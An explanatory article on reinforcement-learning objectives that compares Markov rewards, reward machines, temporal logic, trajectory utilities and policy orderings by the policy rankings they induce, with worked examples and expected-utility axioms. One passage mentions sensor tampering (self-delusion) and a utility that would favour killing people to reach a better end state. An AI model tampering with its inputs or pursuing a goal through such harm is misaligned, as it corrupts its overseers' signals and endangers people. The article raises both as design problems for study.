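# Policy orderings and trajectory utilities as objectives for reinforcement learning

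## How an objective ranks policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step it observes its surroundings and picks an action, and a new state follows. A designer has to supply the objective that defines how well the agent acts. The usual objective is a reward, a number the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. Two more general kinds of objective don't score each step separately. A trajectory utility assigns one number to a whole course of events. A policy ordering ranks the agent's policies, its possible ways of behaving, directly from best to worst without needing numbers.

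These objectives look very different, but each one ranks policies from better to worse, so researchers can compare objectives by the rankings they produce. Two objectives are equivalent in a given environment if they produce the same ranking there, and one kind of objective is more expressive than another if it can produce more rankings.

### Environments, policies and trajectories

An environment consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a distribution of starting states. It contains no objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses a very small environment in which the agent starts inside and chooses at each step whether to stay or leave. Once it leaves, it remains outside for good.

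A policy gives the probability of each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so in this environment it is defined by α, the probability of leaving at each step while the agent is still inside. The agent always stays if α = 0 and leaves at once if α = 1. A history-dependent policy can also depend on the past. One example is "stay twice, then leave", which no α can reproduce because the agent must act differently at the second and third steps even though it is in the same state.

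A trajectory is one complete, infinite sequence of states and actions. In the stay-or-leave environment, trajectories differ only in how many times the agent stays before leaving, or in whether it leaves at all. A policy acting in an environment generates a probability distribution over trajectories, which Subramani and colleagues call a trajectory lottery. If the agent leaves with probability α at each step, it leaves after exactly k stays with probability (1 − α)^k · α. For α = 0.2, the probability is 20% for leaving at once, 16% for leaving after one stay, and 12.8% for leaving after two. The probability of never leaving is zero for every α above zero, because (1 − α)^k approaches zero as k grows.

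### From an objective to a number

A Markov reward is a number R(s, a, s′) that depends only on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies in [0, 1), so later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite even when the trajectory is infinite. The value of a policy is its expected return.

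Suppose each stay gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The value of a stationary policy is (1 − α) / (1 − 0.9(1 − α)). This is 10 for always staying, 9.08 for α = 0.01, 2.86 for α = 0.2, and 0 for leaving at once. The reward therefore ranks all stationary policies by α, from lowest (best) to highest (worst).

A policy's value can also be computed from its occupancy measure, the discounted expected number of times it makes each transition. For α = 0.2, the occupancy measure consists of 2.86 stays, 0.71 departures and 6.43 steps outside. For any Markov reward, multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. In the stay-or-leave environment, that value is one linear expression in α divided by another, so it either rises all the way from α = 0 to α = 1, falls all the way, or stays constant. No Markov reward can therefore rank a moderate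 α above both extremes.

A reward machine can rank a stochastic policy above both always staying and leaving at once. It is a finite-state automaton that follows the trajectory and changes which reward function applies. Suppose the machine has three states, which record whether the agent has stayed zero times, once, or at least twice. Leaving earns 1 in the third state, and all other rewards are 0. Always staying and leaving at once are then both worth 0, while leaving with probability α = 0.2 at each step is worth 0.37. The history-dependent policy that stays twice and then leaves is worth 0.81, more than any stationary policy.

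Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses formulas instead of rewards. A formula combines statements about single transitions with "not", "and", "or", "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", and is either true or false of a whole trajectory. A policy's value is the probability that the formula is true. For the formula "never outside", always staying has value 1 and every other stationary policy has value 0, so α = 0.01 ranks the same as leaving at once. Limit-average reward, the undiscounted long-run mean reward per step, gives the same ranking if each step inside earns 1, because a finite time inside adds nothing to the long-run average. Subramani and colleagues prove that Markov rewards and reward machines cannot produce this ranking.

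A trajectory utility generalises all of these. It is any function from whole trajectories to real numbers, and a policy's value is the expected utility of the trajectory it generates. The designer doesn't have to compute the utility from individual steps or a formula.

A trajectory ordering ranks courses of events without assigning them utilities, so it doesn't settle how to weigh gambles, and most policies are gambles. Suppose the designer ranks leaving after exactly two stays first, staying for ever second, and all other trajectories last. The policy with α = 1/3 produces the top-ranked trajectory with probability 4/27, about 0.15, and one of the worst otherwise. The ordering doesn't determine whether this policy is better than always staying. If the three levels have utilities 1, 0.1 and 0, the gamble is better; if the middle one has utility 0.5, always staying is better.

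A policy ordering directly ranks all policies in an environment. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it allows ties. Complete means that the designer has compared every pair of policies. Transitive means that if one policy is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

### Three kinds of task

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this hypothesis for Markov rewards in finite environments. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for an agent, Bob. They separate two questions that practitioners tend to conflate, namely what a task is and which signal can convey it to Bob. If a task were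 defined as a reward function, a reward function could trivially convey it, so they define tasks independently of reward, in three ways.

The simplest objective is a set of acceptable policies. Alice chooses them from the deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. A reward function captures her choice if all the acceptable policies share the highest value and every other policy has a lower value. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

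Their second kind of task is a partial ordering of policies, again deterministic ones, so Alice may leave some pairs uncompared. To show why she might want to specify more than a best policy, they use a well-known textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square. If the task is just "reach the goal as fast as possible", it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that idles at the start, though Alice surely cares about the difference.

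The third is a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. It lets Alice express how the agent should reach a goal as well as which goal, for example "get to the goal safely within thirty steps, or else to a halfway point within twenty". A reward captures the ordering if the trajectories' returns agree with it. Abel and colleagues compare single trajectories by their returns, so their definition does not cover gambles between trajectories.

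Abel and colleagues show that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward captures. Their plain-language account of the work gives the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position on the grid.

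In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) sort the counterexamples into two styles. In the first, Alice accepts a single policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but few designers would mind. The second style, which they call entailment, is harder to dismiss because any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes an unacceptable one optimal.

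### An ordering that no Markov reward induces

The standard case of entailment is the XOR ordering, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". Subramani and colleagues adapt it from Abel and colleagues. Picture their version as two rooms, left and right, each with a red and a blue button. Pressing either button takes the agent to the other room, and a fair coin decides where it starts. There are four deterministic stationary policies. Write red-blue for the one that presses red in the left room and blue in the right, and name the others in the same way. The designer wants the agent to do the opposite in the other room:

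red-blue ~ blue-red ≻ red-red ~ blue-blue

The sign ~ marks a tie and ≻ a strict preference.

At every step the agent is in each room with probability one half. The value of a policy under a Markov reward is therefore 1 / (2(1 − γ)) times the sum of the rewards for its buttons in the left and right rooms. This constant is the same for all four policies.

- Red-blue must beat red-red. Both press red in the left room, so those terms cancel, and what remains is R(right, blue) > R(right, red).
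- Blue-red must beat blue-blue. Both press blue in the left room, and what remains is R(right, red) > R(right, blue).

The two inequalities contradict each other. Choosing another discount factor does not help, since γ has dropped out. The looser standard for acceptable policies does not help either. Under any Markov reward, the values of red-blue and blue-red have the same sum as those of red-red and blue-blue, so the first two cannot both be better than the last two.

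The obstacle concerns Markov rewards on the states as given, and other formalisms express the task easily. A reward machine can store which button the agent pressed last and give a reward of 1 whenever the next press differs. The two mixed policies then have a return of γ / (1 − γ), and the uniform ones have a return of 0. In LTL, the formula is "red is always followed by blue, and blue by red". A Markov reward would also work if the designer added the last button pressed to the state.

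Using several rewards at once also avoids this limitation. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that, for any given set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward characterises the set, where a policy is acceptable if its value reaches a minimum in each dimension. In the two rooms, this can be done with one reward for pressing red and another for pressing blue. With γ = 0.9 and a minimum value of 5 for each reward, the mixed policies are acceptable because they reach exactly 5 in both, while the uniform policies fail because they reach 10 in one and 0 in the other.

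To measure how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is decent evidence that the XOR ordering is not a rare exception. The shares themselves have little practical meaning, though, because the sets were drawn at random and not from the things people want done.

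### Comparing formalisms by their orderings

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, Subramani and colleagues extend the comparison from Markov rewards to seventeen formalisms. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every environment, X can induce every policy ordering that Y can. One ordering that Y can induce and X cannot, in one environment, is enough to show that X cannot express Y. They determine whether X can express Y for all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, counting each formalism paired with itself.

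The main reason to compare objectives by their whole policy orderings is that training often fails to find the best policy. In the stay-or-leave environment, the reward of 1 per stay and the formula "never outside" have the same best policy, which is always to stay. Yet an agent that improves from α = 0.2 to α = 0.1 gains under the reward but not under the formula, so the two objectives would guide a learner very differently. Subramani and colleagues add that orderings are the finest unit of comparison they know of. A set of acceptable policies discards differences among the policies inside it and among those outside it, so any contrast between formalisms that shows up in such sets shows up in orderings too. Decision theorists have also long studied which preference orderings a utility function can represent, and Subramani and colleagues wanted to keep the parallel.

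Unlike Alice's, their orderings are complete and cover stationary policies that randomise as well as deterministic ones. They exclude history-dependent policies because common learning algorithms such as Q-learning produce only stationary ones. If one formalism cannot express another over stationary policies, it still cannot when history-dependent policies are included, but several positive results no longer hold. For instance, two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they have the same trajectory distribution, but a reward machine can give different values to two history-dependent policies with the same occupancy measure.

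The formalisms that matter most for trajectory utilities and policy orderings are these:

| Formalism | What the designer supplies | What decides a policy's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | a number per transition and a discount factor | expected discounted sum |
| Limit-average reward | a number per transition | expected long-run mean per step |
| Reward machine | an automaton that switches between reward functions, and a discount factor | expected discounted sum |
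| LTL | a formula | probability that the formula is true |
| Trajectory utility | a number per trajectory | expected utility |
| Function of the trajectory distribution | a number per distribution | that number |
| Policy ordering | the ranking | the ranking itself |

Subramani and colleagues arrange all seventeen formalisms in a diagram, with the more expressive ones higher up. Markov rewards are below reward machines because a reward machine with only one state is a Markov reward. Reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward are side by side because each can induce orderings that neither of the others can. Trajectory utilities are above all three because they include each as a special case. The trajectory determines a reward machine's discounted sum, an LTL formula's truth value (1 or 0) and a long-run average reward, and the policy's value under each formalism is the expectation of that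 number.

Functions that assign a number to each trajectory distribution are one level higher in the diagram. Expected utility is one such function, but a designer may prefer another, such as one that scores a policy 1 if it brings about some event with probability at least one half and 0 otherwise. The diagram splits into two branches above these functions. One branch assigns a number to each policy and the other ranks trajectory distributions without numbers, and each can express objectives that the other cannot.

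Policy orderings stand above both branches, and so above every other formalism. This holds by definition, because the designer can directly specify any ranking that another formalism induces. Even in the stay-or-leave environment, the designer must then rank a continuum of policies, one for every α between 0 and 1.

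## Trajectory utilities compared with reward machines and temporal logic

Write u(ξ) for the utility of a trajectory ξ. The value of a policy π is then

J(π) = E[u(ξ)]

In the stay-or-leave environment, let u(k) be the utility of leaving after k stays. A stationary policy with α > 0 has the value α·u(0) + α(1 − α)·u(1) + α(1 − α)²·u(2) + …, while always staying has whatever utility the designer gives to never leaving. The designer can choose these utilities freely as long as the sums are finite. If leaving after k stays were worth 2^k, every policy with α between 0 and 1/2 would have infinite value, and the utility couldn't rank α = 0.3 against α = 0.4. Bounded utilities avoid this problem. Using the expectation rather than, for instance, the worst case is also an assumption about risk, and it rests on the axioms of expected-utility theory.

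### Where the idea comes from

Utilities of this kind come from theoretical work on agents more capable than any that existed at the time. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, defined an agent's utility over its interaction history, the full record of its actions and observations, instead of giving it a reward signal. When observations can mislead, an agent with such a utility may score better by tampering with its sensors than by changing the world, a problem known as self-delusion. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment from its interactions and compute utility from that model. In the environments considered here, the agent observes the true state, so a trajectory records what actually happened and the problem doesn't arise.

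In his post *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong asks whether utilities and rewards are different objects. His rewards can depend on the whole history so far, and his utilities apply to complete worlds, each of which includes the agent's full history. He thinks utilities are most useful to a designer who knows which outcomes are ideal, and rewards to one who knows which moves are good locally. A commenter gives a case where the path matters as well as the outcome. In the example, a world with happier people is better than the present one, but the agent can reach it only by killing everybody and replacing them. A utility defined on the final state favours the killing, but one defined on the entire sequence of states can rank the happier world highly if the agent starts there and very low if the agent gets there by killing.

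*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, a utility over finite and infinite histories. The usual discounted sum of rewards is one of many possible utilities.

### Limit-average reward as a special case

Reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward are all special cases of trajectory utilities, but the argument for limit-average reward needs a small repair. Subramani and colleagues argue that a trajectory's mean reward always converges because the rewards are bounded, but bounded rewards don't guarantee convergence. Suppose an agent earns 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on. Its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The result still holds because a stationary policy in a finite environment produces such trajectories with probability zero, so the designer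 can give them any utility without affecting the policy's value. However, a history-dependent policy could be designed to produce this pattern, and its limit-average reward would then be undefined.

### A utility that none of the three can match

Reward machines value policies continuously, so a small enough change in a policy's probabilities changes its value by as little as one likes. The stay-or-leave environment shows why. Compare always staying with leaving at probability α. Until the agent leaves, both policies generate the same transitions, and the probability that it has left by step t is 1 − (1 − α)^(t+1). If no reward is larger than M in size, the rewards at step t can differ by at most 2M, and only if the agent has left. Adding up over all steps gives an upper limit on the difference in value:

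2Mα / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α)))

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 1.83M for α = 0.01, 0.20M for α = 0.001 and 0.02M for α = 0.0001. It approaches zero as α does, regardless of how many states the machine has, because an early departure is unlikely and discounting shrinks the effect of a late one.

LTL has a different restriction. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces only one trajectory, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the policy's value is 1 or 0. No formula can therefore put three such policies in strict order. Subramani and colleagues use an environment with one state and three actions, where a Markov reward of 1, 0 and −1 for the actions strictly orders the three policies that always repeat one action. Limit-average reward has a third restriction, which is that it doesn't depend on what happens in any finite opening stretch. If two routes lead to the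 same final state, it must rank them equally, even though an LTL formula can require one of the routes.

A single trajectory utility can combine these difficulties. Give the agent in the stay-or-leave environment two actions once it is outside, c and d, and let it choose between them at every step. The utility is 2 if the agent stays for ever, 1 if it leaves and then does only c, and 0 if it leaves and ever does d. The stationary policies now fall into three classes:

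| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| always stay | 2 |
| leave with any probability α > 0, then always do c | 1 |
| leave with any probability α > 0, then do d always or sometimes | 0 |

All the policies in the middle row tie, including those with a tiny α, so a reward machine would have to give them all the same value. By continuity, always staying would then have that value too, but the utility ranks it strictly higher. LTL fails because always staying, leaving at once for c, and leaving at once for d are three policies in strict order, each with only one possible trajectory.

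Limit-average reward can rank those three, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for staying, c and d. But it fails for an agent that leaves and then does c 99% of the time and d the rest. This agent will eventually do d, so its expected utility is 0, the same as for always doing d. Its long-run average is 0.99 times the reward for c plus 0.01 times the reward for d, which equals the average for always doing d only if the two rewards are equal. In that case, always doing c also ties with always doing d.

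These failures aren't equally serious. The limitation of LTL disappears in this example if the designer can weight several formulas. The utility is then twice the truth value of "never outside" plus the truth value of "eventually outside, and only c from then on". The failure of reward machines depends on the infinite horizon. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step has about a 99.9% chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps, and few designers would consider it as bad as one that leaves immediately. The two agents are equally bad in the example only because the utility doesn't depend on when the agent leaves.

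### Finite horizons

If the utility depends only on the first T transitions, a reward machine can reproduce it exactly. The machine has one state for every possible history shorter than T transitions, so its state records the full history. It gives zero reward until transition T, when it gives u(ξ)/γ^(T−1) and moves to a final state where all rewards are 0. Discounting multiplies this reward by γ^(T−1), so the return is u(ξ). For T = 3 and γ = 0.9, for example, the machine gives u(ξ)/0.81 at the third transition. Every policy, including those that depend on history, therefore has the same value under the machine as under the utility.

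The drawback is the size of the machine. With n possible transitions at each step and a horizon of T steps, it can need 1 + n + n² + … + n^(T−1) states to store the histories. For n = 10 and T = 12, that is about 111 billion states. Many utilities need far fewer, because histories can share a state when the differences between them don't affect the utility of what follows. For example, a machine that rewards leaving after exactly two stays only has to count to three.

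Armstrong proves a similar equivalence with rewards spread over the steps. He fixes a reference policy and sets each step's reward to the change in expected utility it brings, calculated as if the agent will follow the reference policy from then on. These changes add up to the final utility minus its expected value at the start. The starting value doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the rewards and the utility favour the same policies. His rewards give the agent earlier feedback than a single reward at the end, but they require exact knowledge of the environment's probabilities. Armstrong notes that his proof covers only agents that calculate these expectations perfectly.

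### Infinite horizons and continuous utilities

When the horizon is infinite, no finite machine can have a state for every history. A finite machine can still approximate the utility if the utility is continuous, meaning that for every tolerance ε there is some T such that any two trajectories with the same first T transitions have utilities within ε of each other. The designer can then give each history of T transitions the utility of any one trajectory that begins with it, and build the finite-horizon machine for those utilities. Each trajectory's utility is off by at most ε, and so is each policy's value. Two policies whose true values differ by more than 2ε therefore keep their order, although policies that tie under the utility may receive different values from the machine.

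A simple case shows how large the machine can get. Suppose an agent chooses at each step between working, for a reward of 1, and resting, for 0, with γ = 0.9. Its utility is the square of its return, which ranges from 0 to 100. Two trajectories that agree for T steps have returns within 10 × 0.9^T of each other, so their utilities differ by at most 200 × 0.9^T. This bound first falls below 1 at T = 51. A machine with a separate state for each 51-step history would need 2^51 states, more than two quadrillion. A much smaller machine is enough here, because histories of the same length with nearly equal running totals can share a state.

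Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, arrive at the same remedy by considering learning algorithms. One of their utilities is −|ω − G|, where G is the return and ω is a target, for an agent that should gather enough of some resource but no more than it needs. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. That equation assumes that rewards add up in the same way whatever came before. With a target of 10 and no discounting, however, one more unit is worth +1 to an agent that has 9 and −1 to an agent that has 10. The algorithm can't determine which applies from the current state alone, so Vamplew and colleagues suggest adding the record of past rewards to the state.

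Taken to its limit, this approach includes the whole history in the state. A Markov reward on the enlarged states can then express anything that a reward on histories can. But the agent never visits the same enlarged state twice in one trajectory, and it learns little from experience unless it can generalise between similar histories. A policy that is stationary on the enlarged states is also history-dependent on the original ones, so comparisons of formalisms over stationary policies no longer apply directly.

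None of this helps much with discontinuous utilities. One example is the utility that is 1 if the agent never leaves and 0 otherwise. A trajectory in which the agent leaves after a million steps is identical to one in which it stays forever for those million steps, yet their utilities differ by 1, and the difference remains 1 however long the agent waits before leaving. Armstrong uses a utility of this form as his counterexample. If the reference policy is certain to leave eventually, the expected utility is 0 after every history, so every reward in his construction is 0, even though always staying would achieve a utility of 1.

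If the reference policy is to always stay, the construction works in this environment, but the rewards are unbounded. Leaving must reduce the discounted return by 1 whenever it happens, so the penalty at step t must be 1/γ^t to cancel the discount. For γ = 0.9, the penalty is more than 37,000 at step 100 and keeps growing. A reward machine has only finitely many reward values, so it cannot produce these penalties.

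Discontinuous utilities can also leave the agent with no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* restricts its agent to continuous utilities and gives an example in which the agent should take a certain action eventually, but always does better by waiting one more step. In the stay-or-leave environment, this happens if leaving after k stays is worth k/(k + 1) and never leaving is worth 0. Continuity also makes it easier for an algorithm to learn an objective from experience.

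### Describing trajectories and ranking policies

Published comparisons of reward machines with LTL can seem to contradict each other. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than LTL. It equates them with regular expressions, which describe patterns in finite sequences, and notes that they cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence. Subramani and colleagues, however, find that each formalism can do things the other cannot. Much of the disagreement arises because "express" can mean either describing a function of trajectories, such as which trajectories count as successes, or inducing a ranking of policies.

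LTL can describe infinite behaviour that regular expressions cannot, but it doesn't cover everything they can describe. Calling regular expressions "less expressive" is therefore too simple, even as a claim about descriptions. For example, a regular expression can describe the condition that the agent leaves after an even number of stays, and a two-state automaton can track it by switching states at every stay. No LTL formula can express this condition, because LTL cannot track whether a count is odd or even over an unlimited number of steps.

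The same condition shows how much the two meanings can differ. Let the utility be 1 if the agent leaves after an even number of stays and 0 otherwise. A stationary policy with α > 0 then has the value 1/(2 − α), which is 0.56 for α = 0.2 and 1 for a policy that leaves at once. Always staying has the value 0. The utility therefore ranks the stationary policies by α, with the highest first. The LTL formula "the agent leaves at the first step" has the value α, so it gives the same ranking. A Markov reward of −1 per stay also gives this ranking, although neither it nor the formula describes the utility itself.

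The difference reappears when policies can depend on history. Among policies of the form "stay k times, then leave", the utility assigns one value to every policy with an even k and a lower value to every policy with an odd k. An LTL formula could match this ordering only by being true for every even k and false for every odd k, and LTL cannot express that condition. A reward machine cannot match the ordering either. As k grows, the returns for even and odd k both approach the return for never leaving, so the machine cannot keep a constant gap between them.

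Neither reward machines nor temporal logic can compare two counts that have no upper limit. Suppose the agent presses a red or a blue button at each step, after which the process stops with a probability of 10%, and the utility is 1 if the agent has pressed red more often than blue by then and 0 otherwise. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot track how far one count is ahead of the other, and no LTL formula can express the condition either. A trajectory utility can express it by assigning 1 to the trajectories with more red presses and 0 to the rest. However, a Markov reward of 1 for each red press ranks stationary policies in the same way as this utility, because their expected utility increases with the probability of pressing red.

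### Storing a whole trajectory in one return

Subramani and colleagues also prove that trajectory utilities are no more expressive than a formalism in which the designer supplies a Markov reward, a discount factor and a function f. The value of a policy is E[f(G(ξ))], where G(ξ) is the return of trajectory ξ, so f applies to each return before the expectation is taken. Vamplew and colleagues call this criterion "expected scalarised return" and use it with one reward or several. The formalism looks much weaker than trajectory utilities because a single return seems to lose most of what happened, since many different courses of events could add up to the same total.

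The proof chooses the rewards so that this never happens. Number the n possible transitions from 0 to n − 1, and let the reward for each transition be its number. If the discount factor is small enough, the return records the transitions one after another, like the digits of a decimal number. Take ten transitions and γ = 1/20. A trajectory that begins with transitions 3, 1 and 4, and then repeats transition 0 for ever, has the return

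3 + 1/20 + 4/400 = 3.06

To recover the trajectory, we read off the whole number, 3, and subtract it. We multiply the remaining 0.06 by 20 to get 1.2, whose whole number is 1. We subtract 1 and multiply the remaining 0.2 by 20 to get 4, and so on.

The discount factor has to be below 1/n. With n = 10 and γ = 1/10, transition 1 followed by endless 0s would have a return of 1, and so would transition 0 followed by endless 9s, just as 0.999… equals 1 in ordinary decimals. With γ = 1/20, all the transitions after a given step together contribute at most 9/19 as much as a difference of 1 at that step. This is too little to cancel the difference, so no two trajectories have the same return. The designer then defines f to decode the return into its trajectory and look up that trajectory's utility. This gives f(G(ξ)) = u(ξ) for every trajectory, so each policy has the same value under f(G) as under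 u.

All of the designer's preferences are in f. The rewards only label the transitions, and a different numbering would work equally well with a different f. The proof also needs infinitely precise numbers, so the construction fails very quickly in practice. Computers usually store real numbers in double precision, with 53 binary digits, which leaves gaps of about 1.8 × 10^−15 between neighbouring numbers from 8 to 16. In the example with ten transitions, one unit of reward at the twelfth step adds 4.9 × 10^−15 to the return, which is still enough to register. At the thirteenth step it adds only 2.4 × 10^−16, which is lost in rounding. As a result, f cannot depend on what the agent does after about twelve steps.

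Double precision can encode fewer steps in larger environments. With 1,000 possible transitions and γ = 1/2,000, it handles only about four steps when the first reward is large. More digits would help, but storing the return exactly takes more memory than storing the history. With ten possible transitions, the encoding uses 4.3 bits per step, while listing the transitions takes 3.3.

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies on arbitrarily complex functions and infinite precision. They suggest repeating the comparison while limiting the precision of the return, or requiring f to be continuous or monotonic. They add that in many practical situations it would be reasonable to treat trajectory utilities as strictly more expressive than functions of several returns, and functions of several returns as strictly more expressive than functions of one.

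A function of one return is far more practical when the return already measures something the designer cares about. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that has promised its customers a certain amount of ore. The return is the amount mined, and the utility is its market value, minus a contractual penalty and an estimate of the reputational damage if the amount falls short. Suppose a unit of ore is worth 1, the contract requires 50 units, and a breach costs 30, including the reputational damage. Normal operations always yield 60 units, while exploratory digging yields either 130 units or none, with equal probability. Exploration has a higher expected yield, 65 units, but its expected utility is only 50, against 60 for normal operations. Here f depends only on the total and whether it reaches 50, so ordinary rounding errors hardly matter unless the total is almost exactly 50.

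## What a trajectory utility assumes about risk

The mining company's best policy depends on the cost of a breach of contract, even though that cost never changes how the company ranks its three possible yields. Normal operations are better if a breach costs 30, but exploration is better if it costs nothing. To choose between policies, the company has to know how much better one trajectory is than another, not just how they rank.

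The same thing can happen with any three trajectories where A is better than B and B is better than C, if one policy always produces B and another produces A or C with equal probability.

| Utilities of A, B and C | B for certain | Even gamble on A and C | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | B for certain |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | the gamble |

The trajectories have the same ranking in both rows, but the ranking of the policies is reversed. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses this comparison to show that a designer needs preferences over gambles as well as outcomes.

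A trajectory ordering is ordinal, so only the order matters, while a trajectory utility is cardinal, so the differences between utilities matter too. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, the utility of B is the probability of A at which the designer would be indifferent between B and the gamble. Raising the utilities in the first row to the seventh power keeps the trajectories in order but lowers B to 0.48, which makes the gamble preferable to B. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes a comparison between gambles, so a single utility means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that two utility functions can give the same state of affairs very different numbers and still mean the same thing, provided they represent the same preferences.

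A trajectory utility can represent risk aversion about quantities such as ore. If the company had no contract and its utility were the square root of the ore it mined, normal operations would have an expected utility of 7.7 and exploration only 5.7, although exploration yields more ore on average. However, the value of a policy is always its expected utility, so a trajectory utility can't represent risk aversion about utility itself.

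### Four axioms for trajectory distributions

The usual argument for averaging utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived the rule from four axioms in the 1940s. Here, the axioms constrain how a designer ranks trajectory distributions. For two such distributions L and N, pL + (1 − p)N denotes the distribution that draws a trajectory from L with probability p and from N otherwise.

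- Completeness and Transitivity: the ranking of all distributions L, M, N and so on is complete and transitive, like a policy ordering.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then for some p the designer is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.

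Completeness allows two options to be tied but not incomparable. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers consider incomparable. A small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may leave incomparable options incomparable. Transitivity excludes cycles of preferences, and few designers would object to it.

Continuity is a stronger assumption than it seems. Let L be a delivery that arrives a minute early, M one that arrives on time, and N one that injures a pedestrian. If the designer values the extra minute at all, Continuity implies that some positive risk of injury is worth taking for it. A designer who gives safety absolute priority must therefore reject the axiom, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that such preferences can lead to a list of rewards ranked by priority.

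The independence axiom requires that a component common to two gambles not affect their ranking. It is the axiom that forces the designer to take averages, and most of the disputed cases concern it.

For finitely many trajectories, a ranking of all the distributions over them satisfies the four axioms exactly when some trajectory utility represents it. The proof assigns a utility of 1 to the best trajectory and 0 to the worst. Continuity implies that every other trajectory ties with some gamble between these two, and its utility is the probability of the best one in that gamble, called the break-even probability. Independence implies that the designer can replace any trajectory with the gamble it ties with. For example, suppose A is the best trajectory, C is the worst, and B ties with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. A policy that produces A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C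 with 0.3 is then exactly as good as one that produces A with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and C otherwise. The same replacement reduces every policy to a gamble between the best and worst trajectories, and the probability of the best one is the policy's expected utility.

The four axioms are not enough when there are infinitely many trajectories, because the theorem covers only finite gambles. In the stay-or-leave environment, any α strictly between 0 and 1 gives positive probability to infinitely many trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose adding Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle: if every trajectory that L can produce is at least as good as M, then so is L, and the same holds for "at least as bad". Together with the other axioms, this principle requires every policy to have a finite value, which rules out unbounded utilities such as 2^k for leaving after k stays.

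Subramani and colleagues conclude that a designer who accepts the axioms and judges policies only by their trajectory distributions gains nothing from an objective more expressive than a trajectory utility. Any objective that a trajectory utility cannot express must either violate an axiom or rank policies differently when they have the same trajectory distribution. They ask whether reasonable objectives do this but do not settle the question.

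The theorem also requires a ranking of every distribution, including those that no stationary policy can generate, and the designer may not have all these preferences. In the stay-or-leave environment, no α produces an even mix of staying forever and leaving at once. If the designer ranks only the values of α, Independence never applies, because mixing the distributions of two such policies never gives the distribution of a third. Similarly, Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objects to arbitrary gambles over courses of events because the agent never faces these choices.

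### One dose and a fair coin

The best-known challenge to Independence is about fairness. An agent has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. The designer doesn't mind who gets it, but prefers a policy that gives each an even chance over one that is certain to choose Ann or one that is certain to choose Ben. The economist Peter Diamond raised a case of this kind in 1967, objecting to John Harsanyi's use of the axioms for a whole society's preferences. Mark Machina retold it in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), with a mother who has one treat and two children.

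No trajectory utility can represent this ranking. If both trajectories have utility u, a policy that gives Ann the dose with probability p is worth pu + (1 − p)u = u, so every p ties. The conflict comes from Independence. Start from Ann ~ Ben and mix each side equally with Ben:

½Ann + ½Ben ~ ½Ben + ½Ben

On the right-hand side, Ben is certain to get the dose, so the toss must tie with giving it to him outright. A function of the trajectory distribution can rank the toss higher. For example, the designer can score each policy 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that Ben gets the dose. This score is 1 for an even chance and 0 when the outcome is certain.

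Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend Independence by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If the coin gives Ben the dose under both options, the choice between them makes no difference. If it landed the other way, the choice is between Ann and Ben, and the designer is indifferent. In either case, nothing seems to make one option better.

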